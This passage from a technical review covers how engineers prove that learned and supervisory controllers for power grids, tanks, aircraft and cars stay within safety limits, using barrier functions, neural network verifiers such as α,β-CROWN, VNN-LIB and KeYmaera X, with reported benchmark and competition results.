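A supervisory controller on a grid rarely acts directly on the quantity it protects. It might change the set point of an exciter, which regulates a generator's voltage, or of a governor, which regulates a turbine's power. The change affects the protected quantity only after those devices respond.

In the tank example, the standard barrier condition can fail if the controller can command only how fast the inflow changes. At 1.2 m, with an inflow of 50 m³/h and a demand of 150 m³/h, the level is falling by 1 m per hour. With k = 1, the condition allows it to fall by only 0.2 m per hour. No command can change the inflow instantly, so the condition is false whatever the controller does.

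Higher-order barrier functions act earlier. They start with ψ₀ = b and define

ψₖ = dψₖ₋₁/dt + αₖ(ψₖ₋₁)

until the command appears in the formula. The filter keeps the last of these functions at zero or above. This keeps the one before it from becoming negative, and so on down to b, provided that all of them start at zero or above. For the tank, ψ₁ is already negative in the state just described, so a system that starts correctly and keeps ψ₁ at zero or above never gets there.

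Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, applied this method to detailed models of two standard test grids, the four-generator Kundur system and the ten-generator IEEE 39-bus system, which represents New England. The command first appeared in the third derivative of frequency. It first appeared in the fourth derivative of voltage on the smaller grid and the fifth on the larger one, whose exciters add another delay.

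In these models the set points enter the algebraic equations directly, so the barrier condition would also involve the rate at which the command changes. Albustami and colleagues therefore passed each command through a short lag of 0.02 seconds for voltage or 0.05 seconds for frequency. An operator would have to install this lag as part of the controller, and the proof covers only the system that includes it. The theory also assumes that loads change smoothly, since repeated differentiation would turn a sudden jump into an infinite value.

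The limits were 0.95 to 1.05 pu for voltage and 0.5 Hz either side of nominal for frequency. Albustami and colleagues report barrier values, which correspond to the following extremes if each voltage excursion was a dip:

| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 generators, load up 5% in 0.2 s | 0.91 pu | 0.97 pu |
| 4 generators, one generator trips | 0.66 Hz below nominal | 0.62 Hz below nominal |
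| 39 buses, load up 15% in 1 s | 0.84 pu | 0.92 pu |
| 39 buses, load up 20% in 2 s | Voltage collapse after 2.61 s | 0.91 pu, no collapse |

The filter helped in every case but enforced the limits only in the first. Its commands had narrow bounds, and near the limits no permitted command satisfied the barrier condition. So that it always has a solution, the optimisation lets the filter violate the condition for a large penalty. The filter did so at some point in all four runs, including the successful one, so the invariance theorem does not cover any of them. A simple formula can check in advance whether the best permitted command would satisfy the condition under the worst disturbance.

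Albustami and colleagues used reachability analysis to obtain full certificates, but only for milder cases. Loads rose by 2% and could differ from the forecast by about 1%. On the four-generator grid, all four supervised voltages stayed at least 0.013 pu inside their limits for 1.5 seconds. On the 39-bus grid, all ten generator speeds stayed at least 0.40 Hz inside theirs for 2.5 seconds, and the calculation took about eight minutes. They had to keep the loads within a narrow range because bounds on the derivatives alone would have allowed a load to grow to some 4,000 times its normal size.

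When the filter might intervene, the reachability program treats the filter's command as an unknown value within the permitted bounds. The resulting certificate therefore doesn't depend on which permitted command the filter chooses. It would also cover a learned supervisor whose commands pass through the same lag and stay within the same bounds.

### What the methods give up on large networks

The online part of the method is reasonably fast. On the 39-bus grid with the 15% load rise, the filter took 7 milliseconds per step on average and 38 milliseconds at most, compared with an interval of 20 milliseconds. The obstacle is the one-time preparation of the formulas, which took seconds for a model with about 60 algebraic variables and minutes for one with about 170. For a 140-bus grid with about 600 algebraic variables, it did not finish in practical time.

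On the 39-bus grid, the filter supervised voltage at only seven of the ten generator buses, because some of the others were already outside the limits at the start. It also did not supervise buses without generators, which have no local device for controlling voltage.

One way to handle larger networks is to let each device run its own filter. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, designed such filters for inverters, the electronic converters that connect batteries and solar farms to the grid. They began with an ideal central filter that makes the frequency limits invariant in a simplified model but needs data from the whole network. Each local filter approximates it using only its own measurements of the frequency and its rate of change.

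Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese prove a bound on how far the frequency can stray outside its limits, rather than exact invariance. With perfect measurements and enough power, the bound over a fixed period shrinks in proportion to the filter's response time. Measurement errors add an amount to the bound that a faster filter does not remove.

The filters were tested in a detailed simulation of a modified 39-bus grid with five inverters and five conventional generators. The load jumped by a total of 525 MW, and the frequency at the inverters had to stay within 0.07 Hz of nominal. The frequency fell below this range at several inverter buses without the filters, and at none with them. The filters also worked when inverters replaced two more generators.

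In another run, two inverters reached their power limits and could not deliver the full correction, and the frequency at one of them fell below the allowed minimum. There were no violations at response times up to about 0.012 seconds, but they grew at longer response times, and they began earlier in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model used for the design. An operator could allow for small violations by giving the filters a narrower band than the grid needs.

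These filters protect only frequency, and Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese leave voltage to future work. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) lists other open problems, including how to choose mutually compatible local conditions and how to ensure that a suitable action exists when power and stored energy are limited. For an invariant to hold for good, the state has to include a battery's remaining charge, just as the tank's state includes the last inflow.

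## Can a neural network be proved to meet its postcondition?

The tank's postcondition requires an inflow within the permitted range for the current level. Suppose a trained network chooses that inflow. A proof has to cover every level between 1 and 5 m. In general form, the claim to prove is

∀x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ Y

where f is the network, X is the set of inputs that the precondition allows, and Y is the set of outputs that the postcondition permits. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification, because it concerns a single decision and leaves out what the plant does next. They describe it as the most mature kind of verification for such policies. A guarantee over time also needs a model of the plant.

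Some policies choose from a list of actions instead of setting a number. The network scores each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. The postcondition then restricts how the actions may rank. For example, "open the breaker" must not have the highest score for any reading within the sensor's error of a given state.

A verifier is a program that searches X for a counterexample, meaning an input whose output lies outside Y. It can find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

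### VNN-LIB and Vehicle

Many verifiers read their questions in a standard text format called VNN-LIB. The network itself stays in a separate file in the ONNX format, which ordinary machine-learning software can run. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the current version. After a line with the version number, the question about the tank could look like this:

```
(declare-network pump
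  (declare-input h float32 [1])
  (declare-output u float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= h[0] 1.0) (<= h[0] 5.0)))
(assert (or (< u[0] 0.0)
            (> u[0] 200.0)
            (< (+ u[0] (* 100.0 h[0])) 250.0)
            (> (+ u[0] (* 100.0 h[0])) 550.0)))
```

The first assertion is the precondition. The second is the negation of the postcondition, because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) therefore means the network meets its contract. An engineer who mistakenly wrote the permitted outputs in the second assertion would get "sat" for any network that outputs even one acceptable inflow.

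Version 1.0 could not express this question directly. It lacked linear arithmetic, such as u + 100h, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. To check an aircraft-taxiing network against a condition of this kind, researchers had to add a connection that carried the inputs through to the outputs. Version 1.0 also had no precise grammar, so different tools accepted different variants of it.

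The new version allows several networks, or several copies of one network, in the same question. An engineer can use two copies of the pump network to ask whether it ever pumps more at a higher level than at a lower one, or use the old network and a retrained one to ask whether their inflows ever differ by more than 5 m³/h. Under version 1.0, people first merged the networks into one file, so they verified a different file from the one in operation.

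Vehicle is a more readable language that sits above such formats. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, illustrate it with a car in a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous readings of the car's position, x₀ and x₁, and outputs a change in velocity, c. Its contract is

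if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

Vehicle compiles this one condition into a penalty for training, a set of queries for a verifier, and code for a theorem prover, in which people build machine-checked proofs about the rest of the system. *Vehicle* (2024) stresses that engineers write the condition in terms of the problem itself, so that other people can read it.

The earliest version, in *Vehicle* (2022), worked with one verifier, Marabou, and one theorem prover, Agda. It already tied the proof to a particular network file with a hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, so a retrained controller needs a new proof.

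### Encoding the network exactly

Each neuron in a typical network calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs, plus a constant, and passes on

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The sums are linear, so the only difficulty is the kink at zero. A mixed-integer program can represent the kink with a variable b that is either 0 or 1, much as SolVRT's solver represents the choice of a moment for "eventually". If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number m, the neuron's output v must satisfy

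v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ m·b, v ≤ z − l(1 − b)

When b = 1, the last condition becomes v ≤ z, which together with v ≥ z forces v = z. When b = 0, the third condition becomes v ≤ 0, so v = 0. These are exactly the two branches of ReLU.

The solver then searches for the input in X that most violates the postcondition. If the largest violation is zero, the network meets its contract; otherwise, that input is the worst counterexample.

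Proving that a network meets its postcondition can take a lot of computing time. Each neuron whose sum can be positive or negative doubles the number of combinations of signs, so 30 such neurons have about a billion combinations and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good solver rules out most of them without trying them, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast for every network.

### Bounding the output

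Verifiers can save time by calculating a range that is certain to contain the network's output but may be wider than the true range. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer.

A network with two neurons shows its weakness:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

The output y is the absolute value of x, so it is never above 1. Suppose the postcondition is y ≤ 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 for their sum. The method cannot decide whether y ≤ 1.5 because it treats the two neurons as independent, although they are never both positive.

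Splitting the inputs at zero proves the postcondition. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. These two cases cover every input, so the postcondition holds.

A method called CROWN can prove this without splitting, because it carries straight lines through the network instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), which means

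ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, which could not happen once interval arithmetic had replaced them with numbers.

For the lower bound, CROWN can use any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives only y ≥ x, and x can be as low as −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, and 0 is the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically to make the bounds as tight as possible.

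Even the best lines can leave a gap. For

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x)

the true maximum is 0, but at x = 0 the upper line for the first neuron is at 0.5 and the lower line for the second is at 0. No choice of slope can therefore prove anything better than y ≤ 0.5. In a network with several layers, the gaps in one layer widen the ranges in the next.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem and calculate new bounds for each part, a method called branch and bound. In the last example, splitting at zero gives y = −x for positive inputs and y = 0 for negative ones, so the gap disappears. For each part, the verifier proves the postcondition, finds a counterexample or splits again.

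Halving every input works for a network with two or three inputs, but with a thousand inputs one round would create 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parts. Verifiers for larger networks often split on the neurons instead, with one part where z ≥ 0 and one where z ≤ 0. β-CROWN uses these conditions to calculate the bounds. GenBaB extends the method to functions other than ReLU, such as the squares and products in the power flow equations, and chooses where to split them. The program α,β-CROWN combines these methods.

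Branch and bound would settle every question of this kind given unlimited time, but in practice the user sets a time limit, and the answer to a hard question is often "unknown".

### Networks that predict optimal power flow

The most detailed test of these methods on power grids concerns optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand and stay within every limit. Solving it exactly is slow because the AC power flow equations are nonlinear. A trained network can estimate the answer much faster, but its estimate may violate a limit.

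*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) trains and verifies such networks for test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. The precondition is that each load's active and reactive power are between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. The largest grid has 503 loads, so its network has 1,006 inputs. The postcondition limits each generator's active and reactive power, the voltage at each bus and the current in each line.

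They compared two designs:

| | Power network | Voltage network |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Active power and voltage set points of the generators | Voltage at every bus |
| How the rest of the grid's state follows | A separate power flow solver | Direct formulas |
| Speed-up over the conventional solver | 40 to 140 times | 6,780 to 60,397 times |
| Supply matches demand | Exactly | Approximately |
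| Limits that the method can verify | Generator active power and voltage | All of them |

The last row follows from the second. A power flow solver repeats its calculation until the result stops changing, so a verifier has no fixed formula through which to carry bounds. The voltage network avoids this problem because every current and power can be calculated directly from its voltages.

All the networks came within 4.2% of the optimal cost on average. They had three hidden layers with 75 to 250 neurons each, which is small by modern machine learning standards.

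### Training against the worst case

Giraud and colleagues train a network to respect limits by calculating CROWN bounds for the whole range of loads during training and penalising the worst violation those bounds allow. The usual method penalises only violations in the training data, but a network can respect the limits at all of its training examples, of which they had 40,000 per grid, and still break them somewhere in between. They used plain CROWN for this step because it is fast and its bounds change smoothly enough for training to reduce them.

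The penalty had to come in stages. For the first 50 of 1,000 passes through the data, the voltage network learned only from examples and ordinary penalties. Worst-case penalties for voltage and current came next, and those for generator power followed after pass 300. Power came last because it is a product of voltage and current, and bounds on a product depend heavily on the ranges of its factors. When two factors both equal 1, the standard linear bounds place their product between 0 and 2 if each factor can range from 0 to 2, but between 0.99 and 1.01 if each can range from 0.9 to 1.1.

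Halfway through training, the method also set half the weights to zero, which makes the network easier to verify. On the 793-bus grid, worst-case training of the voltage network took 28 hours instead of 20.

After training, Giraud and colleagues used the full α,β-CROWN program to look for the smallest ceiling on the violation that they could prove. The program can only check a given ceiling, such as whether the violation is always at most 4, so they used a binary search. They tried a lower ceiling after each successful proof and a higher one whenever the program found a counterexample or ran out of time. If the program proves a ceiling of 3 but times out on every lower one it tries, the reported ceiling is 3, even if the true worst case is 0.5.

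### Violations found and violations ruled out

The table shows the results for the voltage networks on the smallest and largest grids. The test columns give the worst violation among 5,000 test cases, and the ceiling columns give the worst violation that the proof could not rule out. "Ordinary" and "worst-case" refer to the kind of training.

| Grid and limit | Test, ordinary | Test, worst-case | Ceiling, ordinary | Ceiling, worst-case |
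|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, line flow | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.96 | 0.00 |
| 57 buses, voltage (pu) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 57 buses, active power (pu) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 793 buses, line flow | 0.09 | 0.08 | 38.33 | 2.12 |
| 793 buses, voltage (pu) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| 793 buses, active power (pu) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

On the 57-bus grid, the upper bound on line-flow violations is zero, which fully proves that part of the postcondition. For every combination of loads in the range, the voltages the network predicts keep every line within its limit.

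The ceilings are upper limits on how large a violation could be, not violations that anyone found. The 53 pu ceiling would allow a voltage more than fifty times the nominal value, but the worst voltage violation in the test set was 0.01 pu. The ceiling is so high mainly because the bounds are loose and the search stopped early, after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones. More computing time might lower it without changing the network.

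For the same reason, the drop in the ceiling from 53.0 to 0.35 pu does not prove that worst-case training made the network behave more safely. Each network's true worst case lies between its test result and its ceiling, which is between 0.01 and 53.0 pu for the ordinary network and between 0.05 and 0.35 pu for the network given worst-case training. The ordinary network could therefore have the smaller true worst case. The training did make it possible to prove a limit that an operator can rely on, 0.35 pu, whereas a ceiling of 53.0 pu is too high to be useful.

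However, a violation of 0.35 pu is still far more than a grid can tolerate. If a bus may range from 0.9 to 1.1 pu, a violation of up to 0.35 pu allows voltages as low as 0.55 pu or as high as 1.45 pu. At 0.55 pu, the 200 MW data centre in the Texas example could not have stayed connected.

The test results don't show how wide the gap can be, partly because Giraud and colleagues generated examples in which loads tend to rise and fall together, as they do on a real grid. The precondition also allows loads to vary independently, so one can be at 60% while another is at 100%. A precondition that ruled out unrealistic patterns could give lower ceilings, but they would hold only for loads that satisfy it.

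Giraud and colleagues tried narrower ranges, shrinking them from both ends towards 80% of nominal load. The ceilings for the power networks fell to at most 5% of their original values, but those for the voltage networks stayed large even for very small ranges. They attribute this to the nonlinear formulas that turn voltages into currents and powers. The large ceilings may also partly reflect real violations, since the voltage networks for the 300-bus grid broke active power limits by up to 3.80 pu in the tests.

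The penalty also leaves outliers, because it reduces the average worst-case violation rather than the largest. On the 118-bus grid, the ceiling was below 0.5% of the generator's capacity for more than 70% of the generator limits, but it was 10.83% for one generator.

### What clamping can and cannot fix

An operator can cut off a generator set point that exceeds its limit before sending it. If the permitted output lies between p_min and p_max, the rule

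p_min + ReLU(p − p_min) − ReLU(p − p_max)

leaves a permitted request p unchanged and moves any other to the nearest limit. The generator limits then hold for every network, trained well or badly. Giraud and colleagues therefore regard the remaining ceilings for generator power as less serious than those for voltages and line flows. Nobody can clamp a voltage in the middle of the grid, because it results from what all the generators and loads do together.

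However, if the network requests 500 MW from a generator that can supply only 400 MW, clamping the request leaves 100 MW to be supplied from elsewhere. The line flows and voltages then differ from those the verifier checked, so the proof no longer covers them.

For the power-grid neural network, the verified ceilings on generator voltage violations were at most 0.10 pu after worst-case training, and zero on the 118-bus grid. But generator voltages are set points, which an operator could clamp anyway. The method could not verify the line flows, and line-flow violations reached 1.77 pu in the test set for the 300-bus grid.

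The voltage network has a different weakness, which is that its predicted voltages imply loads that do not quite match the real ones. On the 793-bus grid, worst-case training reduced the average match at individual buses from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. The match was much closer on the 57-bus grid, at 98.4% and 96.5%. The real grid would settle at voltages that fit the real loads, but the ceiling of 0.35 pu applies to the predicted voltages, and the postcondition did not limit the mismatch.

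Small errors in predicted voltage can also cause large errors in calculated current. For a line with a very low reactance of 0.0002 pu, an error of 0.01 pu in the voltage across the line changes the calculated current by 50 pu.

### Verification tools in 2026

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, compares tools on the same questions and equivalent hardware. Ladner and colleagues report on 13 tools in 2026. The main track had 3,373 questions, mostly about image classifiers, sentence classifiers and aircraft systems. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of them. It solved all 18 questions about the largest network, which had 138 million parameters, but only 38 of 60 about much smaller image classifiers that the organisers had chosen for their difficulty, so a network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify.

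Second place went to vibecheck, which solved 3,108 questions. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

One set of 69 questions concerns optimal power flow, with networks of up to 402 inputs. The results show how much the tools differ:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 1 |
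| vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 21 |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 0 | 52 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting.

The program that gave Giraud and colleagues high ceilings also scored 68 out of 69 in the competition, but the competition problems are easier. Each precondition covers a limited change around one load pattern for which a good solution exists, and the postcondition allows a set amount of violation. The tools also had an average of ten minutes per problem. The competition result therefore does not give an operator a guarantee for the whole range of loads.

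### Can the verifier be trusted?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that none exists is much harder to check, and verifiers contain bugs like any other software. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou et al., 2025) includes networks trained to have hidden counterexamples that the usual searches miss. Any tool that reports such a network as verified must be wrong, and this test exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

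The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In the main track, NeuralSAT had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, α,β-CROWN had one, and vibecheck and PyRAT had none. Agate had 955 such answers, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples.

These counts can include undetected errors, since the organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance. If a tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof counts as correct. On one set of 200 questions about image classifiers, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may all have been correct, but the scoring method could not confirm this, and the people who set the questions had already removed those with counterexamples that a standard search could find.

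Many verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them at every step, so a proof about exact numbers might not hold for an output very close to the limit. Roy and colleagues therefore require each VNN-LIB 2.0 question to declare its number type, such as 32-bit floating point. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter postcondition, for example that the inflow is at least 1 m³/h inside the tank's permitted range, provided that the rounding error is smaller than that margin.

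In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to produce a proof that a separate program can check. An operator would then need to trust only the checker, which can be far simpler than the verifier.

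## How does a proof about the network become a proof about the plant?

In the tank example, the pump can change its inflow by at most 50 m³/h from one hour to the next. If the pump is off when the water level is 3.0 m and a network leaves it off, the level is still at least 1.5 m an hour later, so a verifier that checks only one hour ahead would accept this choice. But if demand stays at its highest, no permitted inflow can keep the level above 1 m in the next hour.

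To link a proof about the network to the plant's behavior, researchers can take the network's postcondition from a safety proof about the plant, train a second network whose output serves as the proof, or restrict the controller's shape so that every trained version is stable.

### A contract that includes the plant

Differential dynamic logic can describe a controller, a continuously changing plant and a safety condition in one formula. The usual form is

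φ → [(controller; plant)*] ψ

The semicolon means "then", the star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if φ is true at the start, then ψ is true however many times the controller acts and the plant responds.

For the original tank, whose pump can switch freely, φ and ψ are both 1 ≤ h ≤ 5. The controller part is a control envelope, a rule that allows any inflow in the permitted range for the current level. The plant part is the equation dh/dt = (u − d)/100, with any demand d between 50 and 150 m³/h. It can run for any length of time up to an hour, so the formula also covers the moments between decisions.

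KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. An engineer can supply an inductive invariant and guide the proof, and the program checks every step. One proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope.

A method called ModelPlex then turns the proven envelope into an arithmetic condition on a single control action. The condition compares values before the action with values after it, which carry a plus sign. For the tank it is

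h⁺ = h, t⁺ = 0 and max(0, 250 − 100h) ≤ u⁺ ≤ min(200, 550 − 100h)

The controller must not change the level directly. It must reset the clock t, which times the hour, and choose a permitted inflow. The envelope allows every action that meets these conditions, so the safety proof applies to every such action.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, which reduces the problem to using a network verifier to check whether the network's action breaks the ModelPlex condition in any state inside the invariant. If it never does, the paper proves that the network can replace the envelope in the contract and that safety holds for unlimited time.

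For the original tank, the VNN-LIB file in the previous section encodes this same question. An answer of "unsat" therefore proves that the tank stays safe indefinitely, because the permitted range came from an inductive invariant. For the slower pump, the invariant is the table of safe levels for each inflow, and the network that leaves the pump off at 3.0 m fails the check.

### Experiments with aircraft and cars

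The tank's conditions are linear, but those of many real plants are not. A car's stopping distance, for example, grows with the square of its speed. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool that approximates each curve with straight pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. The tool checks each counterexample against the exact condition because the approximation can produce false ones. This check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear within each small region of counterexamples, so the check does not have to represent every neuron.

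In their main test, Teuber and colleagues used networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Each of the eight networks covered a different previous piece of advice and had 270 neurons. The researchers proved two of the eight cases safe when the other aircraft was in level flight, taking about 20 minutes for each. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one of these cases, the network advised a climbing aircraft to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The two cases proved safe for level flight also had counterexamples when the other aircraft could climb or descend.

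*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the method to a published case study of a self-driving car, which came with a written specification and a simulator. The paper first proves that a control envelope prevents collisions with the car ahead on trips of any length, provided the car starts with enough room to brake.

The specification and the simulator define "brake" differently. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s speeds up to 15 m/s when it "brakes". A building controller could have the same mismatch, because a room at 20 °C still heats up when its thermostat is lowered from 24 to 22 °C.

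Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct braking and trained a new network. The verifier found 14,917 regions of counterexamples in 3.6 hours. A counterexample is an action that the envelope forbids, which need not lead to a crash. But simulations based on these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. Cars in the simulator seldom brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

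They then trained a smaller network with frequent emergency braking. It never crashed in 1,000 test runs with a braking car ahead. Yet the verifier found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations based on them produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car ahead. Because the simulator's time step was coarse, the car would have crashed in 40 of these cases even if it had braked as hard as it could, which seemed to contradict the proof.

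### The evidence from infrastructure

The VerSAILLE experiments described here all involve vehicles. Teuber and colleagues tested controllers for aircraft, cars and a Zeppelin. The Zeppelin's steering controller performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input range.

The closest infrastructure case, described in *HyPLC* (Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer, 2019), has no neural network. It is a water treatment testbed run by programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate pumps and valves. Garcia and colleagues built a tool that translates a controller's code into differential dynamic logic, and they added equations for the levels in two tanks. They then used KeYmaera X to show that the code was unsafe. The code closed the inlet valve at a fixed level chosen from experience, but nothing limited the flow, so a tank could overflow before the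 controller's next check.

The corrected code closes the valve when

f > (H − x)/ε

where f is the rate at which the inflow raises the level, x is the current level, H is the upper limit and ε is the time between checks. In other words, the valve closes if the tank could overflow before the next check. KeYmaera X proved the corrected version safe, and the tool translated it back into controller code.

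Garcia and colleagues also compared both versions with four days of data from the testbed. The recorded valve and pump commands differed from those of the original code 439 times and from those of the verified code 238 times, out of about 40,000 possible occasions. Most of the differences occurred during start-up or near the switching levels. The verified code therefore matched the testbed's actual operation more closely, but a proof about the code doesn't cover periods when the equipment does something else.

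For a fixed time between checks and a given setting of the valves and pump, the corrected conditions are linear, so an ordinary network verifier could check a learned replacement for this controller. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) applies the same prover to chemical processes and is another possible starting point.

### Training a network to serve as the proof

VerSAILLE requires a known invariant. Without one, engineers can train a second network, often together with the controller, to act as a barrier certificate or a Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path towards the target. For example, the energy of a pendulum with friction falls until the pendulum hangs still.

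*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the network learns to satisfy the certificate's conditions at sampled states and a verifier then checks them for all states. If the check fails, training resumes. The paper's method avoids this cycle by passing whole sets of states through the network during training.

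*Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) used a neural Lyapunov function as a training penalty for a grid controller. Such a penalty covers only the states seen in training, so the verification step is essential.

When verification fails, the certificate may be wrong or the verifier may be too weak. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) found a condition that is true exactly when a ReLU barrier certificate is correct, so a solver can also prove that a certificate is wrong.

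Most verified examples are small. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), verifying that the Lyapunov function decreases took less than a second for a pendulum, but one to two hours on a CPU for a drone that moves in two dimensions. A GPU cut this to five to eight minutes. Zhang and colleagues verified a neural barrier function for a robot arm in about five seconds, but the network had only four independent trained parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a Lyapunov problem for a drone, with a small neural network modelling the drone's physics. Such a proof applies to the real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the model and the drone.

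Checking a finite grid of points can avoid the need for computationally demanding solvers. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) does this for the power supply of electric railways, using bounds on how quickly the equations and the Lyapunov function V can change. Suppose the rate at which V decreases can vary by at most 10 units per unit of distance, and every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point. If V decreases at a rate of more than 0.1 at every grid point, it decreases everywhere. But as with testing, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables.

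### Certificates for monotone plants

Some plants are monotone, which removes most of these points. In a monotone plant, raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. For example, if a tank with a fixed pumping schedule starts fuller, it will be at least as full an hour later.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this property when the danger lies in values that are too high. They divide the possible states into boxes and train a barrier function B that is also monotone. The aim is to show that if B is at most δ now, it will be at most δ after the next step. For each box, they check only the lowest corner x_low, the highest corner x_high and the extreme inputs:

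if B(x_low) ≤ δ, then B(f(x_high, u_high)) ≤ δ

Here f gives the next state. If a state x in the box has B(x) ≤ δ, then B(x_low) ≤ δ as well, because x lies at or above x_low. The next state f(x) can be no higher than f(x_high), where the check has shown that B is at most δ. So B(f(x)) ≤ δ too, and checking the two corners is enough for the whole box.

The method works without equations, as long as a simulator can calculate the next state from any chosen state and input. On a predator-prey model with three variables, it took 6.2 seconds and 10 samples, while an earlier method based on counterexamples did not finish within 12 hours. The largest example had 13,659 variables, connected like the buses of a large European grid model, and took 13 minutes and 13,666 samples.

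This is far larger than the other certificates, but the plant is much simpler than a real grid. Each bus is an oscillator with one variable, and the model leaves out voltage and generator inertia. Inertia would break the monotone property, because a generator whose angle is further ahead of its neighbours loses speed. Alavi and colleagues point out that a larger monotone system can represent any plant, but they did not test this on a full grid model. The simulator cannot prove that a plant is monotone, so the engineer has to know this from the plant's physics.

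### Repair after a failed proof

If the verifier finds a fault in the controller itself, retraining may remove it but introduce others elsewhere. Blocking the last action before the violation is often too late. In the tank with the slower pump, no rate of inflow is safe once the level is 1.5 m and the pump has been off for an hour. The controller has to act differently an hour earlier, when the level is 3.0 m.

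Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automated this search in a method called ReachECO. It works as follows:

1. Calculate boxes that contain every state the system can reach, one step after another, until a box leads to a violation.
2. Look for a different action in that box that avoids the violation.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for actions that keep the system safe for one step longer.
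4. Combine the new actions with all earlier repairs, and resume the calculation from the first step they affect.

For the tank, step 3 leads back to 3.0 m. If the controller pumps in 50 m³/h at that level, an hour of the highest demand lowers the level to 2.0 m. The controller can then raise the inflow to 100 and then 150 m³/h, so the level never falls below 1.5 m.

As in other reachability analyses, the guarantee holds indefinitely if a new step adds no states to those already reached. Otherwise, it covers only a fixed number of steps. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe, but it may end without determining whether a controller is safe.

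ReachECO requires a controller that divides the states into finitely many cells and takes one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues used learned controllers made of logic circuits, so a repair changes the action in a few cells and leaves the others unchanged. An ordinary neural network doesn't allow such precise changes. The method repaired unsafe controllers in three test problems, again about vehicles (cruise control, docking and driving).

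### Frequency control that is stable by design

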